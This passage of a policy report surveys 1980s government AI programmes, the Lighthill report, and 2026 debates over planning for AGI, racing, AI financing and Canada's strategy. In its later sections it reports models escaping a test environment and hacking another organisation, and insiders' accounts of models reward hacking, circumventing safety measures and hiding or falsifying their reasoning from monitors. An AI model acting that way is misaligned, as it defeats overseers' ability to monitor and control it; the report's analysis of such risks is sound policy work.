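The announcement had effects abroad long before ICOT had built anything. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), the standard history of the American programme, describes Japan's plan as both a threat to American computer scientists and a way to get more money from the government. Members of Congress worried that Japan would overtake the United States in computing, and some found this more alarming than the Soviet Union. President Reagan also wanted to spend more on military research, and researchers at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, already thought that chips, computer design and AI were ready for large advances. Japan's plan helped them argue for a programme that some of them would have wanted anyway.

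In Britain, the computer industry asked for a committee to look into a joint research programme. The government told Parliament in April 1983 that the industry was increasingly worried about overseas competition (Hansard, 1983). The resulting programme took its name from the committee's chairman, John Alvey of British Telecom.

The threat from Japan was smaller than it looked. Roland and Shiman report that the American lead over Japan in AI and software engineering grew during the decade. Strategic Computing, American companies and other federal programmes deserve some of the credit, but Japan had also chosen a poor approach. Officials in Washington and London had reacted to what Japan said it would build, and they had no good way of judging whether it could.

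### Strategic Computing and its demonstrations

Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, imagined the programme as a pyramid. Better chips at the bottom would allow faster computers, which would run better AI software and eventually lead to intelligent machines. He didn't want to promise particular products because he thought research was too unpredictable. His director, Robert Cooper, had to get the money from Congress. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* explains that Cooper was better at selling the programme because he was willing to name what it would produce.

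He promised the army a vehicle that drove itself, the air force an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and the navy software to help commanders plan battles. The plan set the first demonstration of the vehicle for 1985, with harder ones to follow.

The vehicle met its first deadline by driving about a kilometre at walking pace along a test road near Denver. But Roland and Shiman write of "the tyranny of the demonstration". A contractor with a test due in six months has good reason to adjust the software to follow that particular road. Nobody on the programme found a reliable way to solve the underlying problem of making a computer understand what its camera saw when the light changed or a shadow fell across the road. DARPA eventually cancelled both the vehicle and the pilot's assistant, though some of the assistant's components were useful.

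The navy got two working planning systems. Speech recognition and software for understanding ordinary language met or exceeded the goals of the 1983 plan. DART, software added later to plan the transport of troops and equipment, reportedly saved enough money in the 1991 Gulf War to pay for all the programme's AI research. Expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists, were a disappointment because researchers couldn't combine the systems' abilities in one general-purpose system.

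The programme's managers had expected faster computers to make the AI software more intelligent. The programme helped make massively parallel computers practical, but those machines suited problems that programmers could divide into many pieces, such as simulating the weather. Most AI software of the time worked through its steps in order and gained little from them. By 1991 the AI researchers and the computer designers were in separate offices, and the designers were pursuing speed for its own sake.

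Roland and Shiman conclude that the programme failed because its parts never connected. They count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme, none of which lasted. They still think the programme probably spent its money as effectively as any other government research programme, and more effectively than most.

DARPA never publicly explained what had happened to its goal of machine intelligence. It moved on to "high performance computing", and Congress didn't ask about the change. The agency had commissioned Roland and Shiman's history, but a new office director withdrew the funding because he thought a favourable book would look like a whitewash and a critical one would help DARPA's enemies. Shiman then left the project, but Roland finished the book, in which he recommends that Congress order a review whenever it pays for research on this scale.

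### Alvey and the limits of research money

Margaret Thatcher's government disliked industrial subsidies, yet it paid £200 million of the Alvey programme's £350 million cost, with companies paying the rest. Keliher (1987), in *Policy-making in information technology*, asked why ministers who advocated withdrawal from the market had funded one of Britain's fastest-growing industries.

The goal of building intelligent machines influenced Alvey less than it did the other two programmes. Alvey's managers divided the money between chips, software engineering, ways for people to use computers, and "intelligent knowledge-based systems", which were mostly expert systems. They did follow Japan in some areas. One of Alvey's largest projects, Flagship, was a parallel computer for programs written in a style related to logic programming.

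The Alvey programme was good at getting researchers to work together. Stansell recounts in *Alvey Provides Model for Collaboration* that hostility between university and industrial researchers had held back British efforts before the programme began. He says Alvey became a model for cooperative research in Europe and attracted leading scientists back to Britain. Philip Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, gives Japan some of the credit for the improved cooperation. He thinks the Japanese project's main effect abroad was to change how governments organised research, because European companies and universities had barely spoken to each other before.

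Alvey did much less for the industry. Brian Oakley directed the programme, yet in *Look Back in Alvey* he calls its impact less than optimal and argues that paying for research isn't enough to create a high-technology industry. His argument fits Ding's theory that spreading a technology matters more than inventing it. In 1990 Fujitsu, one of the Japanese companies behind the Fifth Generation project, bought 80% of ICL, Britain's largest computer maker and a leading participant in Alvey.

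### The Lighthill report

In 1971 the Science Research Council, which funded most British university science, was receiving more and more applications for AI research. Its chairman asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician with no background in AI, for an independent opinion. *What is science for* (Agar, 2020) reports that Lighthill spent 39 days on it and charged £491.40. The council published his opinion, with replies from other scientists, in what is now called the *Lighthill Report* (1973).

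Lighthill approved of using AI to automate particular tasks and of using computers to study the brain. He criticised the research that was supposed to join these two areas into one science, namely the work on robots and general problem-solving programs. He wrote that a general-purpose program "seems as remote as ever".

Lighthill's main reason was the "combinatorial explosion". If a robot can take any of ten actions at each step, there are 100,000 possible five-step plans and 10 billion ten-step plans, so a computer ten times as fast can look only one step further ahead. He found that programs succeeded when people had built in detailed knowledge of one narrow problem, but those programs were useless for anything else. He wanted researchers to work closely with the industries that would use their results, and pointed to a £40 million Japanese programme to automate factory assembly.

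Lighthill's report on AI was quite good as a forecast. It said that most people who had studied the field thought it unrealistic to expect highly general systems in the twentieth century, and none appeared. Lighthill declined to base any decision on what might happen after 2000. He was too pessimistic, however, about some narrow tasks. Reading handwriting seemed to him "completely out of reach", but by the late 1990s banks and post offices had computers that did it.

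Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, objected in his reply that the work Lighthill wanted to cut was basic research into how intelligence is possible. He doubted that the practical work or the study of the brain could flourish without it.

Events at Edinburgh support him. Donald Michie ran Britain's leading AI laboratory at the university, where researchers had built Freddy, a robot that could assemble a toy car from a heap of parts. Work on Freddy ended after the report. But Edinburgh was one of the places where logic programming began, and in 1982 Japan built its national project on that idea. The same year, a British review recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities, and the council's new plans for AI became part of Alvey, which Britain funded to catch up with the Japanese project.

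Historians dispute the usual story that the Lighthill report caused an "AI winter", a collapse of funding and interest, in Britain and then elsewhere. Agar shows that the council had given Lighthill a preliminary steer, which the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) describes as "quite strong", so the report may have served to justify cuts as much as it caused them. Thomas Haigh goes further in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM), writing that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory.

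Haigh also doubts that the winter happened. Membership of the main American society for AI researchers rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. The best-known American laboratories did find funding harder to get, but Congress had just barred DARPA from paying for research without a direct military purpose, which is enough to explain the difficulty without the Lighthill report. The membership figures are weak evidence about Britain, though. According to a later introduction to the Lighthill report, British academics and funders lost confidence in AI for almost a decade.

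Lighthill never accepted that he had done harm. In 1982 he wrote that his report had greatly helped AI at Edinburgh, because the university reorganised the work and sidelined Michie. Some good research continued there. But Geoffrey Hinton, who took his doctorate at Edinburgh in the 1970s and later did much to develop the neural networks behind today's AI, struggled to find funding in Britain and went to the United States.

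### Did the ambitious goals do harm?

One reading of the 1980s programmes is that a distant goal makes a government choose a technology too early. Japan is the best evidence for this. Its planners had to decide in 1982 what an intelligent computer would need in 1992, and once they had designed a programming language and machines for logic, changing course would have meant starting again. Many of the American goals were also premature, according to Gwern's *ARPA and SCI*.

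Jonathan Bowen, in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, asks what would have happened if Strategic Computing had supported networks instead of AI. While DARPA was spending its billion dollars, Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web with almost no financial support. This example is less convincing because DARPA continued to fund network research outside the programme. It also isn't clear how more money would have helped Berners-Lee, since he needed so little to invent the Web.

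Programmes with practical goals can also make Japan's mistake of committing to one technical method for many years. Japan spent two decades developing high-definition television, a consumer product, and brought it to market as engineers were turning to digital technology that would make its analogue system obsolete. An ambitious goal makes this mistake more tempting, since a government can hardly ask for ten years of funding without some idea of how it will spend the money. But Strategic Computing had an equally ambitious goal and could still drop methods that weren't working.

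On the more favourable reading, the programmes trained people and built industries even though they missed their goals. The evidence for training is good. Japan's programme trained engineers, Alvey trained researchers, and DARPA paid for a service that let American university students design their own chips and have them made. The evidence for new industries is weaker. Speech recognition work attracted commercial partners, but Thinking Machines, the best-known maker of massively parallel computers, filed for bankruptcy in 1994, and Japan gained no new computer industry from logic programming.

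A government could also have trained engineers without promising intelligent machines, and probably for less, but it might not have raised the money. Roland and Shiman suspect that Strategic Computing's success was always partly a matter of packaging, since Congress would not provide a billion dollars for a better-educated workforce. If they are right, the goal of intelligent machines was useful mainly for raising money, and Cooper's demonstrations were what the programme had to deliver in return.

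### How far the comparison goes

The three programmes provide weaker evidence than they appear to, because two of them began partly in response to the first. All three also tried to build AI. Neither the Japanese nor the US government was paying for a body to test dangerous systems, so the programmes' record is a poor guide to whether such a body would waste its money.

In another column for Communications of the ACM, Haigh describes AI's shift from mostly academic work funded by governments in the twentieth century to mostly commercial work funded by investors today. Strategic Computing spent about $100 million a year. Four American companies planned to spend $650 billion on AI in 2026, more than 2,000 times as much after adjusting for inflation. When Britain cut its funding in 1973, researchers had few other sources of money, but a government that withdrew from AI research now would barely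 slow the leading companies. A government also could not commit a whole field to the wrong method, as Japan nearly did at home, unless it funded something on the scale of the Manhattan Project for AGI that a commission proposed to Congress in 2024.

The largest difference is that much of what the programmes promised now exists. Computers translate, hold conversations and drive cars through city traffic. Lighthill's finding that a program worked well only if it was narrow no longer holds, since one language model can do thousands of tasks that nobody programmed it to do. Officials can now try the systems themselves, whereas in 1982 they had to rely on the word of researchers who had built very little. They still have to take claims about how much further AI will go on trust.

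## Does caution mean planning for AGI or declining to?

Officials who have to take claims about AI's future on trust get two pieces of advice about caution. One is that a government shouldn't spend public money or restrict what people may build because of AGI, since nobody can define it or say when it might arrive. The other is that a government shouldn't leave people unprotected against a disaster that many leading scientists think is possible. Both are sensible, but a ministry that follows one can easily violate the other.

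### A goal nobody can measure

*Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025), an article from the Center for a New American Security in Washington, praises Donald Trump's AI Action Plan for leaving AGI out. It calls AGI an "arbitrary term" that may matter to people in the industry but has little to do with the questions that should guide national policy. Milton Mueller of the Georgia Institute of Technology goes further in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a paper in the Journal of Cyber Policy whose subtitle calls AGI an "illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance". Malone, in an article about the paper, concludes that each field needs its own rules instead of one giant AI law, with doctors regulating medical AI and lawyers dealing with copyright.

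Suppose a strategy sets aside £50 million to make the country "ready for AGI" by 2032. One department spends its share on computing power, another retrains teachers, and a third tests frontier models. An auditor in 2032 couldn't tell which of them had wasted the money, because nobody had specified what the country should be ready for. The departments might not notice that they disagreed. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call this unnoticed disagreement an "illusion of consensus", one of six traps that they think talk of AGI makes worse. Salvaggio, who worked on that paper, considers AGI a thought exercise that distracts researchers and policymakers from better-defined goals.

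People disagree about whether AGI already exists. A commentary in *Nature* in early 2026 argued that it does, because language models are broad and capable enough by the standard people apply to each other. *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) disputes this and traces the claim to functionalism, a theory of mind that judges a machine by how it behaves. A plan that starts "when AGI arrives" would already be under way by the commentary's account, but not by Salvaggio's. Trump's renaming order has made the terminology even less precise.

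A strategy can avoid most of this trouble by naming capabilities, as a trigger-based plan does. It can budget separately for AI that breaks into a well-defended network without help, AI that does a month of office work unsupervised, and AI that hides what it is doing from its testers. Governments already plan for things they can't agree on how to define. For example, members of the United Nations train police to deal with bombs even though they have argued for decades about what counts as terrorism.

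Officials can also track the wrong capabilities. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argue that the easier a task is to test, the less it usually resembles real professional work. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth of people who take the American bar exam, but that is little evidence that it could practise law. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 95% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, but the question defined parity by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. A labour ministry would therefore learn more by observing a few law firms than by following exam scores.

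### Who gains from talk of AGI?

Companies have an interest in persuading people that AGI is close. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that AGI's supposedly transformative effects are central to how AI companies pitch themselves to investors. *AGI Hype*, a post on an online forum, calls such talk a fundraising tool and a "policy red herring" that leaves lawmakers less time for copyright, transparency and the concentration of power. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, from Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that "the takeoff has started", which is roughly what his company needs investors to believe.

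But a motive for making a claim doesn't determine whether it is true. A flu vaccine maker profits when people fear a pandemic, and a pandemic may still be coming. A health minister should therefore give little weight to the company's unsupported warnings and ask for hospital records. Officials can treat AI companies the same way. Altman's remark gives them almost no reason to change a plan, while METR's measurements inside Anthropic give them some.

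What a company admits also matters. Its managers gain if investors believe that AGI is near and that they can control it, but they have much less to gain from saying that they can't, since customers might leave and legislators might intervene. Critics answer that even frightening talk makes a product sound powerful, which is sometimes true. But a company loses sales when it delays a product that failed a safety test, so the delay is harder to explain as advertising than an interview about catastrophic risks from AI.

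### The case for expecting slow change

Narayanan no longer argues that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, but he has another reason for not planning around superintelligence. He and Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did. They call AI a "normal technology", and *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) explains that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

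The Knight First Amendment Institute essay separates the stages a technology goes through. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model, and companies turn it into products. People and firms then decide whether to use them, and use eventually spreads far enough to change how whole industries work. A sudden advance in methods doesn't speed up the later stages by the same amount, because each has its own causes of delay.

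Making a reliable product takes longest where mistakes are dangerous. The program AlphaZero could learn chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars had to learn on real roads. Developers gave them a little more freedom only after they had driven safely with less, and this took more than twenty years. Hospitals have reasons to be slow too. A tool from the software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of the cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do after they suspect sepsis.

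People also take time to change how they work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours involved it. If it made people 25% more productive during those hours, it raised productivity across the economy by 0.125% to 0.875%.

Narayanan and Kapoor extend this reasoning to safety. They doubt that anyone would put an unreliable system in charge of something important, because it would first have to prove reliable on something minor. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owner would switch it off long before it ran a factory.

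They want governments to focus on resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage from shocks that nobody can predict in detail. They call three groups of measures "no regret" policies because these would help whatever AI turns out to be. One group protects institutions such as the free press and fair labour markets. Another builds knowledge, for example through research on risks, transparency rules for developers and more technical experts in government. The third includes early warning systems, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

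Narayanan and Kapoor admit that a fourth group of policies could backfire, including releasing models openly to promote competition and dividing regulation among several bodies. If AI is a normal technology, these policies stop a few companies from becoming too powerful and let more people build defences. But they would also make a superintelligent system harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously recommend them anyway, and want governments to be ready to change course.

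They oppose "nonproliferation", by which they mean using licences, export controls or bans on publishing model weights to limit who can obtain powerful AI. They think governments couldn't enforce such limits for long, since many organisations already know how to build capable models. They also think the limits would make accidents worse. If thousands of hospitals and banks depended on the same two or three permitted models, an attacker who found a flaw in one could use it against all of that model's customers.

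*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. A slow start would fit either view, since AI, unlike electricity, might later help to install itself. The reply still agrees with some of the original piece's policy advice, because it considers strong defences even more important if AI is abnormal.

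The argument for slow change doesn't justify putting off action on present harms. In a review for the legal website Jotwell, a scholar who admires the essay points out that its argument doesn't extend to laws on misinformation, deepfakes, lost jobs or environmental damage. The essay predicts that if AI is a normal technology, harms such as discrimination and inequality will matter far more than catastrophes. The ministry in the earlier example that hired inspectors for automated hiring would be following the essay's advice.

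### How the argument has fared in 2026

The prediction about jobs had held up well by May 2026. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan report that the American journalist Derek Thompson had come to agree with them about jobs. Economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed easy to automate.

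Programming has changed faster than they expected. Their 2025 essay said AI's effect on real software engineering seemed modest, but by late 2026 AI wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies. This damages their theory less than it might seem, because programmers can usually run code to see whether it works, and these companies hardly need persuading to use AI. A hospital can't check AI's work as easily and needs more persuading to adopt it.

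Mathematics is a bigger problem for another of their predictions, that there are relatively few intellectual tasks at which AI can far outdo people. In November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which people had failed to prove for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other problems. Mathematicians can use a proof as soon as someone has checked it, without waiting for an industry to reorganise.

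Kapoor and Narayanan also clarified in May that slow adoption is no protection against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for a large organisation to adopt AI. Whether attacks get worse depends on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. They are fairly hopeful, because for years programmers have had automatic tools that find software flaws far faster than people can, and defenders have used them well. But they expect a difficult transition, with schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk, and they think rivals can match the best models within months.

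The most serious evidence against the 2025 essay is an incident involving models that nobody had deployed. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI's benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, which is why they think regulators should concentrate on how people use AI. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped from an isolated testing environment, got onto the internet without permission and hacked into another organisation's systems. CNAS, which a year earlier had told Washington to stop obsessing over AGI, called this a warning shot that Washington must not ignore. A government that regulated only the use of AI would have had no rule that applied to those models until they had already broken into somebody's computers.

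In his July lecture *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) now adds a condition to the theory. He considers it correct "unless and until" there is some break with the past, such as AI that improves itself. He takes that possibility seriously, but he doesn't think any laboratory achievement would suddenly put everybody out of work. In 2025, he and Kapoor thought a gradual increase in automated AI research was more likely than a sudden break. METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic still fits a gradual increase.

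But someone has to notice when the theory's condition no longer holds, and the signs would appear first inside a few companies. So even an official who agrees with Narayanan needs people who can examine unreleased models.

### The danger of racing

Some supporters of planning for AGI want their country to develop it first. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article published by the US Marine Corps University, urges military leaders and policymakers to treat competition over AGI as "an existential contest for the future of human civilization". Critics worry that a government with this belief will make a disaster more likely.

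One danger is that competitors neglect safety. Suppose the leading developer is four months ahead of its rival, and each needs six months to test whether its new model will stay under control. If the leader does the tests and the rival skips them, the rival will release its model two months before the leader. Knowing this, the leader is tempted to skip the tests too. Both could do the tests without the leader losing its lead, but only if each could check that the other was also testing.

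War is another danger. A government that expects its rival to gain a permanent military advantage has a reason to sabotage or attack the rival's data centres before that happens. This is true even if the government has misjudged how close the rival is, or if the advantage would never have materialised.

Narayanan and Kapoor worry less about races, and history partly supports them. American meatpacking, steamboat and aviation companies neglected safety to save money until regulation made them pay for the results. Among self-driving car companies, Cruise lost its licence and fell behind the more careful Waymo, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They also note that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, because a country's accidents mostly harm that country. But they explicitly exclude military AI, where governments most fear coming second. The July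 incident also shows that an AI accident can harm outsiders immediately.

The danger of a race is therefore a good reason not to try to build AGI first, and a reason to guard against it. A government can't negotiate limits with a rival, or check that the rival is keeping to them, unless some of its officials work on AGI. Leaving the term "AGI" out of a strategy doesn't prevent a race, since a plan such as Trump's can speed up work on AGI without mentioning it.

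Those who want to race reply that a country that slows down alone may let a less careful rival win. This is a reason to want an agreement both sides can verify. It's a much weaker reason to hurry if the rival isn't hurrying, and China doesn't appear to treat AGI as an emergency.

### When the treasury needs the boom

A government might also find it harder to restrain AI companies because it needs the money they bring in. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (26 November 2026) credits AI investment with supporting global growth but describes its financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI company that spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. If either company gets into trouble, the other probably will too.

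Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports, citing Bank of England figures, that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, over twice as much as last year. With chipmakers and data-centre operators included, the industry is borrowing more than the British government. The cloud companies' debts and other commitments now exceed $4 trillion, and some of these commitments don't appear on their balance sheets.

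This could affect public finances in at least two ways. The Bank thinks so much borrowing may be raising interest rates for everyone. A government that owes £2 trillion would eventually pay £5 billion more a year for each quarter of a percentage point that rates rise. If AI shares crashed badly enough, investors who needed cash might also sell government bonds, and the government would have to pay more to borrow just as it needed to spend. Public debt is already growing in many countries, which the Bank says leaves their governments less able to respond to a shock.

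The Bank doesn't say that any government's finances depend on AI investment. That is a further guess about taxes and politics, though a plausible one. If AI companies, their staff and their shareholders came to pay a large share of a country's taxes, a finance minister would lose revenue by slowing the industry down. The minister might then find reasons to doubt the government's own testers if they reported that a new model wasn't safe.

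This risk isn't a good reason to leave AGI out of a strategy. Private investors would keep lending either way, and a government that relied on growth from widespread AI adoption to pay for hospitals would run a similar risk. A more useful response is to leave expected AI revenue out of long-term spending plans and to protect the testers' independence and budget before much money depends on their findings.

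### How small a risk can a government ignore?

The best-known argument for taking AGI seriously doesn't require anyone to think it likely. Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher, co-wrote one of the early replies to *Nature*'s 2023 editorial against talk of "AI doomsday". Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, develops the reply into a general rule about risk. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. The worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it.
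2. Human extinction is about as bad as a disaster can get, so people can ignore it only if it's extremely unlikely.
3. Many leading AI scientists think AGI could cause it, and the probabilities they give are far from tiny.
4. Those who dismiss the danger haven't shown that it's unlikely enough to ignore.
5. So nobody should dismiss it yet.

The first step describes how careful institutions already behave. An emergency room treats many people who turn out to be fine as possible heart attack patients, because missing a real heart attack is much worse. Criminal courts accept the opposite error and let some guilty people go, because convicting the innocent is worse. Both require stronger evidence for the conclusion that would do more harm if it were wrong. Price concludes that *Nature*'s editors needed a great deal of evidence to set the danger aside, more than they could have had.

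His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The night before, engineers at the company that supplied the booster rockets had argued for hours that the cold could make the rubber seals fail. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by their recommendation not to launch, and the company's managers overruled them. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of one disaster in 100,000 launches, while its engineers estimated the risk at about 1 in 100.

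Price suggests commercial flying as a very rough guide to the risk people should accept from AI that could threaten the species. He puts serious accidents at about one in 10 million flights. The same chance of losing all 8 billion people alive would still mean an average of 800 deaths. But the aviation figure is per flight, and it's unclear what the equivalent unit would be for AI. A one in 10 million risk per model released would be a very different standard from the same risk per century.

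The usual objection is that if the rule counts even tiny probabilities of huge harms, a ministry would have to act on any threat that was terrible enough, however implausible. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging". An unarmed stranger threatens to kill a million people by magic unless you give him your wallet. You think this almost impossible, so he raises the threat to a trillion people. Under such a rule, he can always get the wallet by naming a larger number.

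Price accepts that this worry is reasonable. He replies that people should judge such claims by the expertise of those who make them, and that the objection doesn't apply to AI because the probabilities experts give aren't tiny.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject those probabilities altogether. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier ones, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the cards. Nobody can do either for AI, so the estimates are personal judgements, which can differ by a factor of ten or more. For the same reason, Narayanan and Kapoor wouldn't trust this reference's earlier calculation about a testing team if it relied on a single figure for the chance of AGI.

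Price replies that decision-makers often have to work with rough figures, because doing nothing is also a decision. The *Challenger* engineers had no large trials of seals in freezing weather either. This argument justifies paying attention, but it doesn't help a minister choose what to do, because drastic action could also cause disasters. A crash programme to build AGI might start a war, and a licensing system might give a government permanent control over a technology that everyone needs. The rule applies to those outcomes too, and people who want to race to AGI can use it as easily as those who want to stop.

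### Warnings from inside the companies

Price acknowledged in 2024 that AI differed from *Challenger* in an important way. *Challenger*'s engineers had designed the part they were worried about, while nobody was about to launch AGI. That difference has become smaller. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, a report for the news site Axios, Mills (2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models.

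These sources described models that were difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Developers train models partly by rewarding them for success at tasks. More capable models have become better at getting the reward by cheating, which sometimes involves getting around safety measures. Researchers used to catch some of this by reading the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before answering. According to the sources, the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them.

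If this is right, it undermines Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that a dangerous system would fail its early tests. The robot that steals paperclips is caught only if its owner can see how it got them. Narayanan and Kapoor considered deception in 2025 and called it an engineering problem, adding that AI could help detect it. Some of Mills's sources also think researchers can fix the problem, while others want their companies to stop training new models.

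Axios's readers can't check much of this. The sources are anonymous, worried employees may be more willing to talk to a reporter, and the article gives no test results. The *Challenger* engineers, by contrast, could name the part and the temperature and say what would happen. But the companies didn't dismiss the concerns. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even when that was costly.

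Several of the employees told Axios they expected executives to choose profit over safety, a fear that should be familiar to critics of AGI talk. The commercial interest that makes companies exaggerate how close AGI is could also make them play down how dangerous their models are. An official who suspects companies of both should want to see the test results.

Some insiders would keep the strongest models inside the companies and let outsiders use them only through particular products. Anthropic's spokesperson answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the July incident supports this. Keeping models internal would also leave a few companies with abilities nobody else had, which is the concentration of power that Narayanan and Kapoor want to prevent.

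### What both kinds of caution would accept

Price's rule and Narayanan and Kapoor's objections conflict less than they seem to. Price argues that the worse a danger is, the less evidence a government needs before taking it seriously. Narayanan and Kapoor are mostly concerned with how much evidence it needs before restricting people. They want stronger justification when a measure responds to harm that hasn't happened yet, when it burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, and when a president or minister imposes it without the normal legislative process. A government can follow both rules if it readily investigates unlikely disasters but requires strong justification before imposing restrictions.

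Keeping options open is another way to do this. *Radical Optionality* argues for it from several assumptions, including that AI as important as the industrial revolution is a real possibility within ten years, that nobody knows what such AI will be able to do, and that governments will have to oversee it in some form. Someone who expects AGI in fifty years would reject the first assumption but might still accept the cheaper measures that follow from it.

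The table sorts some possible measures, and its entries are rough judgements. The last column shows whether people who fear being unprepared and people who fear overreacting could both accept the measure.

| Measure | Cost | Can a government undo it? | Usefulness without AGI | Acceptable to both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and whistleblower protection | Low | Yes | High | Yes |
| Draft emergency laws and lists of experts to call on | Very low | Yes | Moderate | Yes |
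| A team to test frontier models | Moderate | Yes | High, if it also tests for hacking | Yes |
| Screening orders for synthetic DNA | Moderate | Yes | High | Yes |
| Better cyber defences for hospitals and schools | High | Money is spent, but on something useful | High | Yes |
| Power to delay a model's release | Moderate | Yes, but a delay has costs | Moderate | Only if narrow |
| Support for publishing model weights | Low | Not after publication | High | No |
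| Licences to develop frontier models | High | In law, but often slowly | Moderate | No |
| A state project to build AGI | Very high | Partly; rivals may have responded | Uncertain | No |

The first five measures don't require the two sides to agree on a date or a definition, though they may disagree about how large the testing team should be.

The power to delay a release is the hardest case to judge. Kapoor and Narayanan don't strongly object to voluntary testing before release, because it can give hospitals and software companies time to repair weaknesses. A legal power to stop a release is more intrusive, but they might accept one that was limited to thirty days, required evidence of a particular danger and let the company appeal to a court. Someone who shares the fears of the Axios sources would probably want a longer delay, because thirty days may be too short to work out whether a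 model is hiding something.

The two sides disagree most sharply about publishing model weights. Someone worried about concentrated power would consider it cautious because it gives universities, small companies and other countries access to the models, while someone worried about AGI would consider it reckless because nobody could take the models back. A government could compromise by supporting the publication of models that testers have found to be well short of dangerous, but the two sides would still disagree about which models qualify.

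Governments can repeal a licensing requirement more easily than developers can recall a published model, but they don't always give up such powers quickly. The American government once restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations removed most of the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking. The surveillance powers that the FBI gained after terrorists began using dynamite lasted longer.

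Measures that both sides support don't necessarily get enacted. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in May 2026 that both sides already supported transparency rules, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, but that the federal government had still taken no concrete action on them. They argue that this is because resilience requires money from Congress and cooperation from many agencies, while a president can restrict a few companies with one order. If a government neglects the inexpensive measures, drastic ones may therefore be all it can introduce in time after a serious accident.

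## What should countries that do not build the leading models plan for?

Most governments have no leading AI company to restrict. American and Chinese companies build nearly all the best models, so the governments of countries like Canada and Indonesia can't decide whether anyone builds AGI. People in those countries could still lose their jobs to it, benefit from medicines it discovers, or suffer if it escaped its developer's control.

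The Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank, argues that "middle powers", countries with strong institutions and industry but no ability to develop frontier AI, have the most to lose and gain. Governments elsewhere may worry more about being used. Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* (2026) suggests that officials in Brazil, South Africa and Indonesia have to avoid becoming a source of data, a testing ground or a surveillance customer for someone else's AI strategy.

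A small country may also get less from preparing for AGI. In the earlier example, a testing team that probably wouldn't change anything was worth funding only if AGI was likely to arrive within a few years. A testing team in a country with few customers and no AI company of its own is in a similar position. Inspectors who check hiring software don't have this problem, because local employers have to obey local discrimination law no matter who built the software.

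### Canada's "AI for All"

Canada published the first national AI strategy in 2017. Its universities produced much of the research behind today's models, but American companies made most of the money from it. The Government of Canada's latest plan, *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), subtitled "AI for All", came out on 4 June. Its main targets are 60% of businesses using AI by 2034 and, by 2031, up to 250,000 new jobs and a public supercomputer.

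The adoption target could be very hard or fairly easy to reach, depending on what counts as adoption. Statistics Canada found that 12% of businesses had used AI to produce goods or services in the year to mid-2025, and that 14.5% planned to by mid-2026. If the share kept rising by 2.5 points a year, it would be about 35% in 2034. But nearly half the owners of small and medium-sized firms have already experimented with generative AI. If the government counted those experiments, it would already be most of the way to its target.

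The strategy's investments total about C$2.4 billion, not counting money from earlier budgets or a C$500 million financing scheme at the state development bank.

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Affordable computing power for smaller firms | C$700 million |
| Regional help for firms to adopt and sell AI | C$500 million |
| A fund to invest in Canadian AI companies | C$500 million |
| Health projects and health data | C$400 million |
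| Turning research into companies | C$130 million |
| The Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million |
| Help for artists and other creators who use AI | C$50 million |
| Digital skills lessons for children | C$30 million |

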